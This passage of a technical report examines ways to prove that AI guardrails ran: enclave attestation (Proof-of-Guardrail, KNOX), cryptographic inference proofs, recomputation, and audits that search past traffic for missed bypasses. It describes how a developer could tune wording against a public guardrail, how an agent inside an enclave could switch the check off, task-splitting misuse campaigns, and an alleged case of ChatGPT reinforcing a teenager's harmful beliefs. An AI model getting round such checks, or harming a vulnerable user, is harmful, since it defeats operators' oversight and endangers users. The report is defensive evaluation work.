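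When the agent has produced a response $r$ to an input $x$, the wrapper hashes the two together and requests an attestation from the platform. If $m$ is the measurement, the platform returns

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{platform}}(m, d), \qquad d = H(x \parallel r)$$

The signing key belongs to the platform, so the developer can't produce this signature.

The user checks the signature with the platform's public key, calculates the measurement from the public code and compares it with $m$, and hashes their own copies of the input and response to compare with $d$. If everything matches, the published program produced this response to this input. That program releases a response only after applying the guardrail, so the guardrail must have run and the program must have acted on its result. An operator who signs its own log can sign a false entry, but the developer can't do so here because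 it doesn't have the signing key, and the program that requests the signature also runs the check.

The attestation's usefulness depends on what the user checks. In an example from the paper, a user asks a Telegram bot whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token and wants the answer attested. The bot advises against it and adds "tee_verified: true". Any model can write those words without an enclave, so the user has to get the full signed document and check it. Few users will read the wrapper's code, so most will rely on someone else's judgement of what the measurement in that document represents.

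### Tampering tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in an AWS enclave. They tested two guardrails: Llama Guard 3 8B for harmful content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected the tampering in all 210 trials. These tests show that the hashes and signatures work, but did not include an attack on the enclave or on the wrapper from inside.

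The table gives the average times.

| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content guardrail | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to a chat message | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Response to a factual question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |
| Creating the attestation | 98 ms | None | |
| Verifying the attestation | 5 ms | None | |

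For a chat message, one response, one guardrail run and one attestation take about 3.5 seconds in total, compared with 2.5 seconds without the enclave. The individual percentages are approximate because the models ran on outside services whose response times varied widely. The prototype also turns off streaming, so users see nothing until the answer is complete. The researchers expect the system to work with guardrails that check streamed text, but did not test this.

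The enclave needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour, while a typical machine for the same agent without an enclave costs $0.0104. The enclave machine costs 18.5 times as much because it has to keep the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. The difference is modest in absolute terms, at about $138 versus $7.50 over a 30-day month. Fees for calling the language models are extra in both cases.

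### A valid proof from a guardrail that misses

In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe items, so about 46 of every 100 would pass, each with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. The guardrail also flagged about 11 of every 100 safe items.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the chat service's million answers is prohibited, and its output classifier has the same recall. The classifier would miss 46 of the 100 prohibited answers, whether or not the operator attested each check. If a fault caused the service to skip the check on 100 random answers, it would deliver only about 0.005 more prohibited answers on average. Turning the check off for the whole month would add 54. Attestation therefore protects users mainly from an operator who drops the check or chooses which answers to exempt. For rare random faults, attestation is useful because it supports the operator's claim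 that it checked every answer, which even one unchecked answer would refute.

No classifier can enforce some policies perfectly, though a better one would miss less. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a model can output any string, an exact guardrail exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a given string belongs to it. A list of banned words meets this condition. The paper argues that inspecting outputs can't exactly enforce a ban defined by their meaning or effect, and that having a guard in place doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility for what the guardrail enforces.

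A malicious developer can also defeat the guardrail. Because its code is public, the developer can run it privately as often as necessary, find wording that it allows, and instruct the agent to use that wording. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice, though there is no established list of such guardrails yet.

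An operator with a good private classifier may not want to publish it, since that would help outside attackers. It could instead publish the wrapper's code and a hash of the classifier's weights, and let an auditor test the classifier in private. The attestation would then show that the classifier the auditor tested was the one that ran. Other users would have to trust the auditor's results.

### Gaps around the measured program

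The measurement shows which program the platform loaded, but that program may have flaws. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might switch off the guardrail or get a signature for an unchecked response. The measurement would not change, because the platform took it before the agent entered the enclave. To prevent this, the wrapper can accept text instructions from the developer but refuse executable code. This restricts what developers can build, and somebody still has to examine the wrapper for other flaws.

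The measurement also doesn't cover computation outside the enclave. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The attestation shows that the wrapper's code would send the text to OpenRouter and act on the reply, but not which model produced the reply. The wrapper can check that it has connected to the genuine service, but the user still has to trust OpenRouter to run the right model. Running the classifier inside the enclave removes this dependence, but needs more memory and probably a graphics processor (GPU) with its own hardware protection.

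Users also have to trust whoever makes or runs the hardware, in this case AWS, to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. Researchers have published physical attacks that extract secrets from trusted execution environments. An enclave on the operator's own premises, where the operator could carry out such an attack, is therefore weaker evidence than one in a cloud company's data centre.

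A genuine proof can be reused for a different question. The Telegram version leaves the input out of the hash, so a developer could present an attested "Yes, that is safe" as the answer to any question. Including the input in the hash prevents this. Adding a request identifier would also stop the developer from using one proof for two deliveries of the same answer.

The largest gap is that some responses have no attestation. The Telegram bot produces one only when a user requests it or the agent offers it. A developer could therefore run a second copy of the agent without the guardrail and use it to answer everyone who doesn't request an attestation. Valid attestations for some responses don't show that the guardrail ran on the others.

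The chat service could close this gap by sending every answer through the delivery gateway and having the gateway reject any answer without a valid attestation. At 5.1 milliseconds each, a million verifications would take about 85 minutes of computing time over the month. The attestation in the Telegram example is 6,484 characters long, so storing a million of that size would take about 6.5 gigabytes.

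### Attesting verdicts and audit results

Proof-of-Guardrail's attestation doesn't include the guardrail's verdict, so the user has to infer from the public code that the guardrail allowed the response. KNOX (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a system for testing AI agents under a regulator's supervision before release, does record the verdict. For each user request, it writes a policy listing the actions the agent should take, the system calls it may make and the regulations that apply. A monitor inside the enclave compares every proposed action with this policy, then blocks or allows the action. The record links the policy, the actions, the verdicts and hashes of the models in a hash chain, and one hardware attestation covers the whole chain.

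KNOX signs individual entries with a key that it creates inside the enclave and has the hardware certify once. A signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 4 milliseconds for a hardware attestation, so signing a million guardrail verdicts would take less than two minutes of computing time. In the tests, attestation and the related bookkeeping added less than 1% to the running time. That excludes the overhead of the enclave itself, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at less than 7%, citing earlier benchmarks.

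The monitor made no errors when it checked actions against an exact list. It was less reliable when a language model had to judge whether disclosing personal data would violate privacy law. It blocked between 81.8% and 100% of the unlawful disclosures and allowed between 90% and 96% of the lawful ones, depending on the model that ran the agent.

KNOX also shows how attestation can miss a setting that is applied after startup. It restricts the agent's system calls with filters that it installs after the enclave starts. The hardware attests the enclave's initial state, so the attestation can't directly verify that KNOX installed the filters. Duddu and colleagues propose measuring the filters too, but have not built this. The attestation would also be unable to directly verify a guardrail threshold that an operator loads after startup.

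*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to attest that the model answering a user is the one that received a particular score in a safety audit. An enclave first runs the audit and publishes the signed score. Later, another enclave checks the hash of the model it loads, answers the user and signs a statement that links the model, the audit score, the prompt and the response. This would expose an operator who passed an audit with one model and served another. It would not show that a separate guardrail ran, unless the audited program included it. A model with a good score can also still give harmful answers. In one audit, the model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases.

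The prototype ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because the enclave could not use a GPU. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is 2.2 times the cost on the same processors without an enclave and about 48 times the cost on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the GPU comparison as 21.7 times, but its price table shows that this figure is for processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

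### Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation

An operator can prove the computation mathematically instead of relying on secure hardware. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash. For each reply, it then produces a proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

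Anthropic released a prototype of this kind, FlashProve, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needed 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. If each of the chat service's million requests had 1,024 tokens, proving them all would keep nearly four H100s busy for the month and produce about 19 terabytes of proofs.

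That is slow, but much faster than it used to be. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve can't yet handle more than 1,024 tokens of context or models that choose words at random. It also proves an integer version of the model, which may give different answers from a service that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

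*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete replies, including any random sampling, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proofs are not zero-knowledge and would expose secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so the system suits models with public weights. On a standard set of texts, the integer version of the main test model had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. An operator who wanted such proofs would have to serve the integer version to everyone and test its accuracy again.

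Both systems prove what a language model computed, not that a guardrail checked the result. But some guardrails are themselves language models, and an operator could prove their verdicts instead of the chat model's answers. This should take less computation, because the guardrail is usually much smaller. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the most likely one after the given text. That is a serious limitation for a chat reply, but it might be enough for a guardrail whose verdict is the single word "safe". FlashProve would need to be adapted for Llama Guard 3, because it works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token.

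### Checking by recomputation

If an auditor has the model, the simplest check is to run it again. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which other participants recheck each reply. Checking a reply is much faster than generating it, because a verifier who already has the reply can process all its tokens at once instead of one at a time. The verifiers compare the model's internal values with those the original computer reported, and allow small differences because processors round numbers differently. The protocol is secure only if most verifiers in the whole network are honest.

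The paper gives the cost of verification as about 1% of the cost of the original computation. According to its formula, that share is

$$\frac{T_{\text{prompt}}}{T_{\text{prompt}} + T_{\text{output}}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The result is 1% only if the answer is about 99 times as long as the prompt. If they are equally long, it is 50%. A guardrail model reads a long text and returns a verdict of a word or two, so rechecking it costs almost as much as the first run. It may still be affordable, because guardrail models are small and the auditor can recheck a random sample.

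Some newer methods reduce the work by checking only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along a path through the network. The client checks the revealed values in about 12 milliseconds, but may miss a change elsewhere in the network. An older system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. With *TensorCommitments* (2026), the server's extra work took less than 1% of the time needed for inference.

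*Maverick* (2026) requires no extra work from the server. The client checks the server's calculations as they arrive, using 3.3 gigabytes of stored data for a model with about 400 gigabytes of weights. This could suit customers who want to verify an openly available model, but a person using a chat service on a phone is unlikely to store that much data.

The table compares the main systems.

| System | What it binds together | Reported cost | Whom or what one must trust |
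|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Guardrail code, response and, optionally, input | 25% to 38% more time, 18.5 times the hourly machine cost | AWS, the wrapper's code, any outside model service |
| KNOX | Policy, actions, verdicts, model hashes | Less than 1%, plus the cost of the enclave | Intel, NVIDIA, the judge model |
| Attestable Audits | Model, audit score, prompt, response | 2.2 times ordinary processors, about 48 times a GPU | The hardware vendor, the quality of the audit |
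| FlashProve | Committed weights, text, next token | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | The cryptography and the verification software |
| Sable | Committed weights, prompt, full reply | 41 to 50 times the serving time | The cryptography and the verification software |
| VeriLLM | Model, prompt, reply | About 1% if the answer is much longer than the prompt | A majority of the verifiers |

The methods also differ in whether they show that the check came before delivery, as version 3 requires. Proof-of-Guardrail and KNOX control the release of the response or action, so their attestations show that the check came first. A cryptographic proof or a recomputation shows only the verdict the classifier gives a text. An operator who skipped the check in June could run the classifier in July and produce a valid proof. To rule this out, the auditor would need a trusted timestamp showing that the verdict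 existed before delivery.

### When attestation is worth its price

Attestation is not worth buying for an operator that only wants to find its own faults, because receipt entries and marker requests find most of them for much less money. It also adds little if an independent company already hosts the classifier and keeps a complete log of its verdicts. If the classifier misses nearly half of prohibited content, the operator should improve it before paying to prove that it ran.

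Attestation is most valuable when the operator has a reason to skip the check and its customers have no other way to find out. Jin and colleagues describe such a situation, in which many unknown developers offer agents on public platforms and there is no auditor whom everyone trusts. A larger service might need attestation if one unchecked answer could do serious harm, or if a contract or regulator required evidence for every response. The guardrail should already have performed well in adversarial tests, and the service must be able to withhold any response that lacks a proof.

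The hardware might cost the chat service little. Ten machines like the one in the experiments would cost about $1,400 a month, though a protected GPU for the classifier would add to that. The larger burdens are probably the engineering, the review of the wrapper's code, and the extra second each user waits. An operator could limit these burdens by attesting only the routes where a prohibited answer would be most dangerous, but its claim about the other routes would then rest on its ordinary records.

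Cryptographic proofs make more sense for a few disputed or randomly chosen answers than for all traffic. At Sable's price, an auditor could get proofs for 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each for about $64. The auditor would have to choose the requests after the operator had committed to its records. Otherwise, the operator could run the guardrail only on the answers it expected to have to prove.

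## Searching past traffic for bypasses the guardrail missed

The record shows "allow" for any prohibited answers the output classifier missed, even if the classifier ran on all 995,900 answers the chat service delivered. The operator therefore has to find them without relying on the original verdicts, and has five ways to look.

| Method | Finds best | Tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Random review by people | Common misses of any kind | Rare abuse by a few accounts |
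| Targeted review of suspicious accounts and sessions | Repeated attempts, split tasks, conversations that escalate | Attackers who never triggered a block or who changed accounts |
| Re-scoring stored text with a newer classifier | Misses that the newer classifier recognizes | Weaknesses that both classifiers have |
| User reports | Content that users did not want | Content that users asked for |
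| Paid reports from outside testers | New techniques | Earlier use of the same technique by others |

### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 995,900 answers, chosen at random, and find no violations. The zero-success formula used for red-team tests applies here too. If $N$ is the number of answers, $n$ the number reviewed and $c$ the share of violations that reviewers recognize, the 95% upper bound on the number of missed items is

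$$M_{\max} \approx \frac{2.996 \, N}{n \, c}$$

With perfect reviewers, the bound is about 0.1% of answers, or roughly 1,000 missed items. If reviewers catch only 80% of violations, the bound rises to about 1,240 missed items. At one minute per answer, the review takes 50 hours.

As with an automated grader, the operator can estimate $c$ by planting known prohibited answers, including disguised ones, in the sample without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers recognize 40 of 50 planted answers, the estimate is 80%, but with so few, the true figure could plausibly be from 66% to 90%. If $c$ is 66%, the bound is about 1,500.

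Reading more answers lowers the bound, but slowly. If $D$ items were missed and perfect reviewers read a random share $f$ of all answers, the chance that they see none of the missed items is about $(1-f)^D$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of ten missed items, they would have to read 26% of the answers, or about 258,000. If only one item was missed, they would have to read 95% of the answers to have the same chance, which would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Reviewers who catch 80% of violations would have only an 80% chance of finding that item, even if they read every answer once.

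A sample can therefore put an upper limit on how common misses are likely to be, but it can't establish that there were none. One violation among the 3,000 would refute the operator's claim and suggest about 330 in the whole month, though an estimate based on a single case is very rough.

Reviewers need the surrounding conversation to recognize intent spread over several messages. If they read 300 conversations with ten answers each and find no bypasses, the safer calculation uses $n = 300$ rather than 3,000, because answers within a conversation are not independent. This gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of conversations that contain a bypass.

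### Rare abuse by a few accounts

Random sampling can miss an attacker whose prohibited answers are all in one account, because it gives every answer the same chance of review. Suppose one account obtained 20 prohibited answers during the month and nobody else obtained any. A random sample of 3,000 answers has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Those 20 answers could do more harm than hundreds of borderline insults spread among other users, but they barely affect the overall rate.

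Targeted review improves the odds if the operator can guess where to look. Suppose 5,000 of the allowed answers came from accounts that also triggered at least one block, and the attacker's account is among them. If reviewers read 1,000 of these at random, they have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. They can spend the other 2,000 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 990,900 answers. If they find nothing in that sample, the bound is about 1,480 missed items instead of 1,000, which is a small drawback given the much better chance of catching the attacker.

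Other useful signals are an "allow" soon after several blocks, the same unusual wording in several accounts, and a claim of permission saved in memory. Searching for alarming words is less reliable. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that Charbel Habib believes ChatGPT convinced his 15-year-old son Mathias, who later died, that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Habib said that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing", which a list of alarming words would be unlikely to include, occurred 32 times in three of his son's sessions.

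The operator shouldn't use the share of violations in a targeted review to estimate the rate for the whole service, because it chose those accounts for being suspicious. Finding no violations in a targeted review is also weak evidence that no attacker succeeded at the first attempt, since such attackers never triggered a block.

### Re-scoring with a newer classifier

A newer classifier can rescan the whole month in a few hours or days of computing time. Suppose the original missed 100 prohibited answers, and the newer one flags 60 of them along with 0.05% of permitted answers, for a total of about 558. Reviewers who read all the flagged answers would find the 60 violations, but they would probably find none in a random sample of the same size.

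The threshold can be much lower than in live use, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time instead of blocking a customer. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers would have about 9,960 false alarms to read, which would take 166 hours at one minute each. That may be worthwhile for weapons or child abuse material, but probably not for rude language.

A new classifier will probably find a smaller share of past misses than its published recall suggests, because an earlier classifier has already failed to recognize these answers and a successor trained on similar examples may miss them too. A model from another developer, or one that reads the whole conversation, is more likely to have different weaknesses.

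If a second method finds violations independently, the operator can estimate how many both methods missed. Suppose users report ten real violations, and re-scoring had already found six of them. Re-scoring then seems to find about 60% of violations, so its 60 finds suggest a total of

$$\hat{M} = \frac{60 \times 10}{6} = 100$$

Ecologists call this capture–recapture and use it to count animals. It assumes that re-scoring finds reported and unreported violations at the same rate. Users tend to report blatant answers, which classifiers also recognize most easily, so the true total is probably higher than 100.

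The newer classifier may also apply a newer policy, but reviewers have to judge its flags under version 3, the policy in force when the service delivered the answers. The operator should store the new scores as separate entries with their own dates, so that no one mistakes the classifier's July results for what the guardrail recognized in June.

### Reports from users and paid testers

Users report content that upsets them, including upsetting answers to harmless questions, but they rarely report an answer they worked to obtain. Victims and journalists can report some of what users don't, as they did with the Grok images, but only if the content reaches them. If the report button attaches the request identifier, the operator doesn't have to search for the exchange using only a cropped screenshot.

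An operator can pay people to find and report bypasses that the guardrail missed. Their reports usually reveal a technique, which the operator then has to look for in its own traffic, because the tester doesn't know who else used it. A month without reports is weak evidence that the guardrail missed nothing if few people tried, so the operator should record how many testers took part and for how long. It should also record which kinds of misses earn a reward, because testers have little reason to report the others.

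A paid tester can also refute the claim by accident, because a prohibited answer that the live service gives a tester has reached a user and is therefore a bypass. To avoid this, the operator can run the programme on a separate copy of the service, or exclude registered test accounts from the claim before the month begins.

### How past misuse came to light

Developers' misuse reports mostly describe large or long-running operations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier for this kind of activity. In November 2025 it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers claimed to be doing defensive security tests and split their work into small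 tasks. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, then took about ten days to establish the campaign's extent.

In both cases, checks on individual messages had let at least some of the work through, and the company found it by examining activity across accounts and sessions. Someone who asked for one dangerous answer and left would be much harder to find that way. The reports don't show how much misuse the companies missed, so a developer that publishes more cases may have better detection, more misuse or both.

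Outsiders uncovered several of the bypasses that became public in 2026. Cisco Talos found its cases in logs that hackers had accidentally exposed, Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and reporters tested Grok themselves.

### Text that nobody can reread

All these methods except outside reports need stored text, and a report is hard to confirm without it. Suppose 200,000 of the 995,900 answers went to business customers whose contracts prohibit the operator from keeping any text. Reviewers can then draw their 3,000 answers only from the other 795,900. If they find nothing, the bound is about 800 missed items among the 795,900, and it doesn't cover the 200,000. An attacker may also prefer an account without stored text.

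The operator can reduce this gap by running a second, different classifier on such answers, then deleting the answers and keeping only the scores. A high score would show that an answer needed attention, but nobody could confirm this later without the text. The business customers could also search their own copies, though they may not want to report their employees. Otherwise the operator has to leave these answers out of any claim based on the review.

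Where text exists, operators can protect customers' privacy by removing names and other personal details before review. But this can hide violations such as the disclosure of a home address.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used ChatGPT for months before his death on 11 April that year. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, they learned of the conversations only by searching his devices after he died. Their lawyers use moderation scores as evidence, alleging that OpenAI's system analysed every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

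The lawyers argue that OpenAI detected the danger but did not act on it. They allege that its systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text and had refused to generate an image of a public figure for him. If so, the moderation system had the same effect as a guardrail in detect-only mode. They also allege that the system missed Adam's last photograph, scoring it 0% for self-harm, although it showed preparations for his suicide and the earlier conversation made its meaning clear.

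The date each score was produced matters as much as its value. The passage listing the scores calls them OpenAI's real-time records but doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained them. If OpenAI's systems produced the scores when the messages were sent, the scores are evidence of what the company could have known in early 2025. If somebody ran the messages through the moderation software later, the scores show only that the software could recognize them. Original log entries with trusted timestamps would settle when the scores were produced.

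Even genuine flags would not establish 377 bypasses, because a flag shows only that a message concerned self-harm, and the count doesn't separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's. A supportive reply to someone in distress may be what the policy requires. According to the complaint, the policy also changed. In May 2024 OpenAI allegedly replaced refusals with an instruction to keep talking, and on 12 February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content", while still instructing the model to try to prevent imminent harm. A reviewer would need to judge each answer by the rules in force on its date.

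Reviewers would also have to read whole conversations. The lawyers cite OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on tests with longer dialogues. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions".

OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, arguing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) states that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave the court the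 transcripts under seal. The post doesn't mention the flag counts. Both sides' numbers could be correct, because a service can flag hundreds of messages, recommend help a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer. Checking whether that happened would require matching each flag with the reply that followed it.

The filing also blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and notes that the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide*. That may matter for legal liability, but it doesn't help determine whether a bypass occurred, since people who evade a guardrail usually break the terms of use.

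The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the California courts combined Raine with 11 other cases after a hearing in January 2026. Their pretrial work takes place in San Francisco. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed basic questions still open, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service, so a court could decide the case without ruling on the flags. The families' suits were still in progress when KQED covered them on 1 December 2026, and the counts remain allegations.

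A search based on the operator's own policy will miss harmful answers that the policy permits, because reviewers who apply it correctly will record no violation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that in a newer suit, the parents of Bowen Wan object to OpenAI's policy itself, which treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice.

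### Steps after a discovery

Suppose that on 20 July a reviewer at the chat service finds a prohibited answer from 12 June. The service deletes text after 60 days, so it would delete this conversation on 11 August. The operator should first preserve the conversation, along with the log entries, the guardrail's settings and any web page or file the model read. It should also suspend routine deletion for all traffic, because the service otherwise deletes about 33,000 requests a day that may contain the same technique. It should then hash the preserved files and get a trusted timestamp, so that it can rebut any later accusation that it edited them after the discovery.

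Next, the operator establishes when the answer was delivered, because that determines which policy and guardrail version applied. The operator also needs the date when the weakness began, which may be much earlier. If guardrail version out-7 has the weakness and went live on 20 April, every answer since then is in doubt. The operator should also record the date of discovery, because customers and regulators will want to know how quickly it acted.

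To classify a bypass, the operator starts with the log. An "allow" verdict recorded before delivery suggests evasion, and the text should show which kind. A missing verdict, or a flag that the service ignored when the policy required a block, suggests non-enforcement. The repair depends on which of the two happened, because retraining a classifier won't help if the route never called it. The operator should also rate the severity, since dangerous content may justify shutting down a feature until the repair is ready.

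A lasting repair has to cover the technique behind a bypass, but a quick one might block only the exact wording. After each repair, the operator should retest with the original prompt and with reworded and translated versions, and should include testers who know about the change. Rerunning only the reported prompts is not enough, as X and xAI learned in the Dutch case over Grok's images. The retest should also include harmless requests on the same subject, because a hurried repair can easily block them. It should cover every route to the model, since the operator may have updated only some of the servers.

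Finally, the operator searches past traffic for other uses of the technique. It can read the rest of the account's history, re-score all stored text with the repaired classifier, and look for similar prompts from other accounts. The weakness began on 20 April, but the stored text goes back only to 21 May. For the 31 days in between, about a million requests, the operator has only hashes. It can use them to find an exact copy of the prohibited answer but not a reworded one. Any earlier claim that no guardrail was bypassed in those 31 days is therefore now doubtful, and the operator should inform everyone who relied on it.
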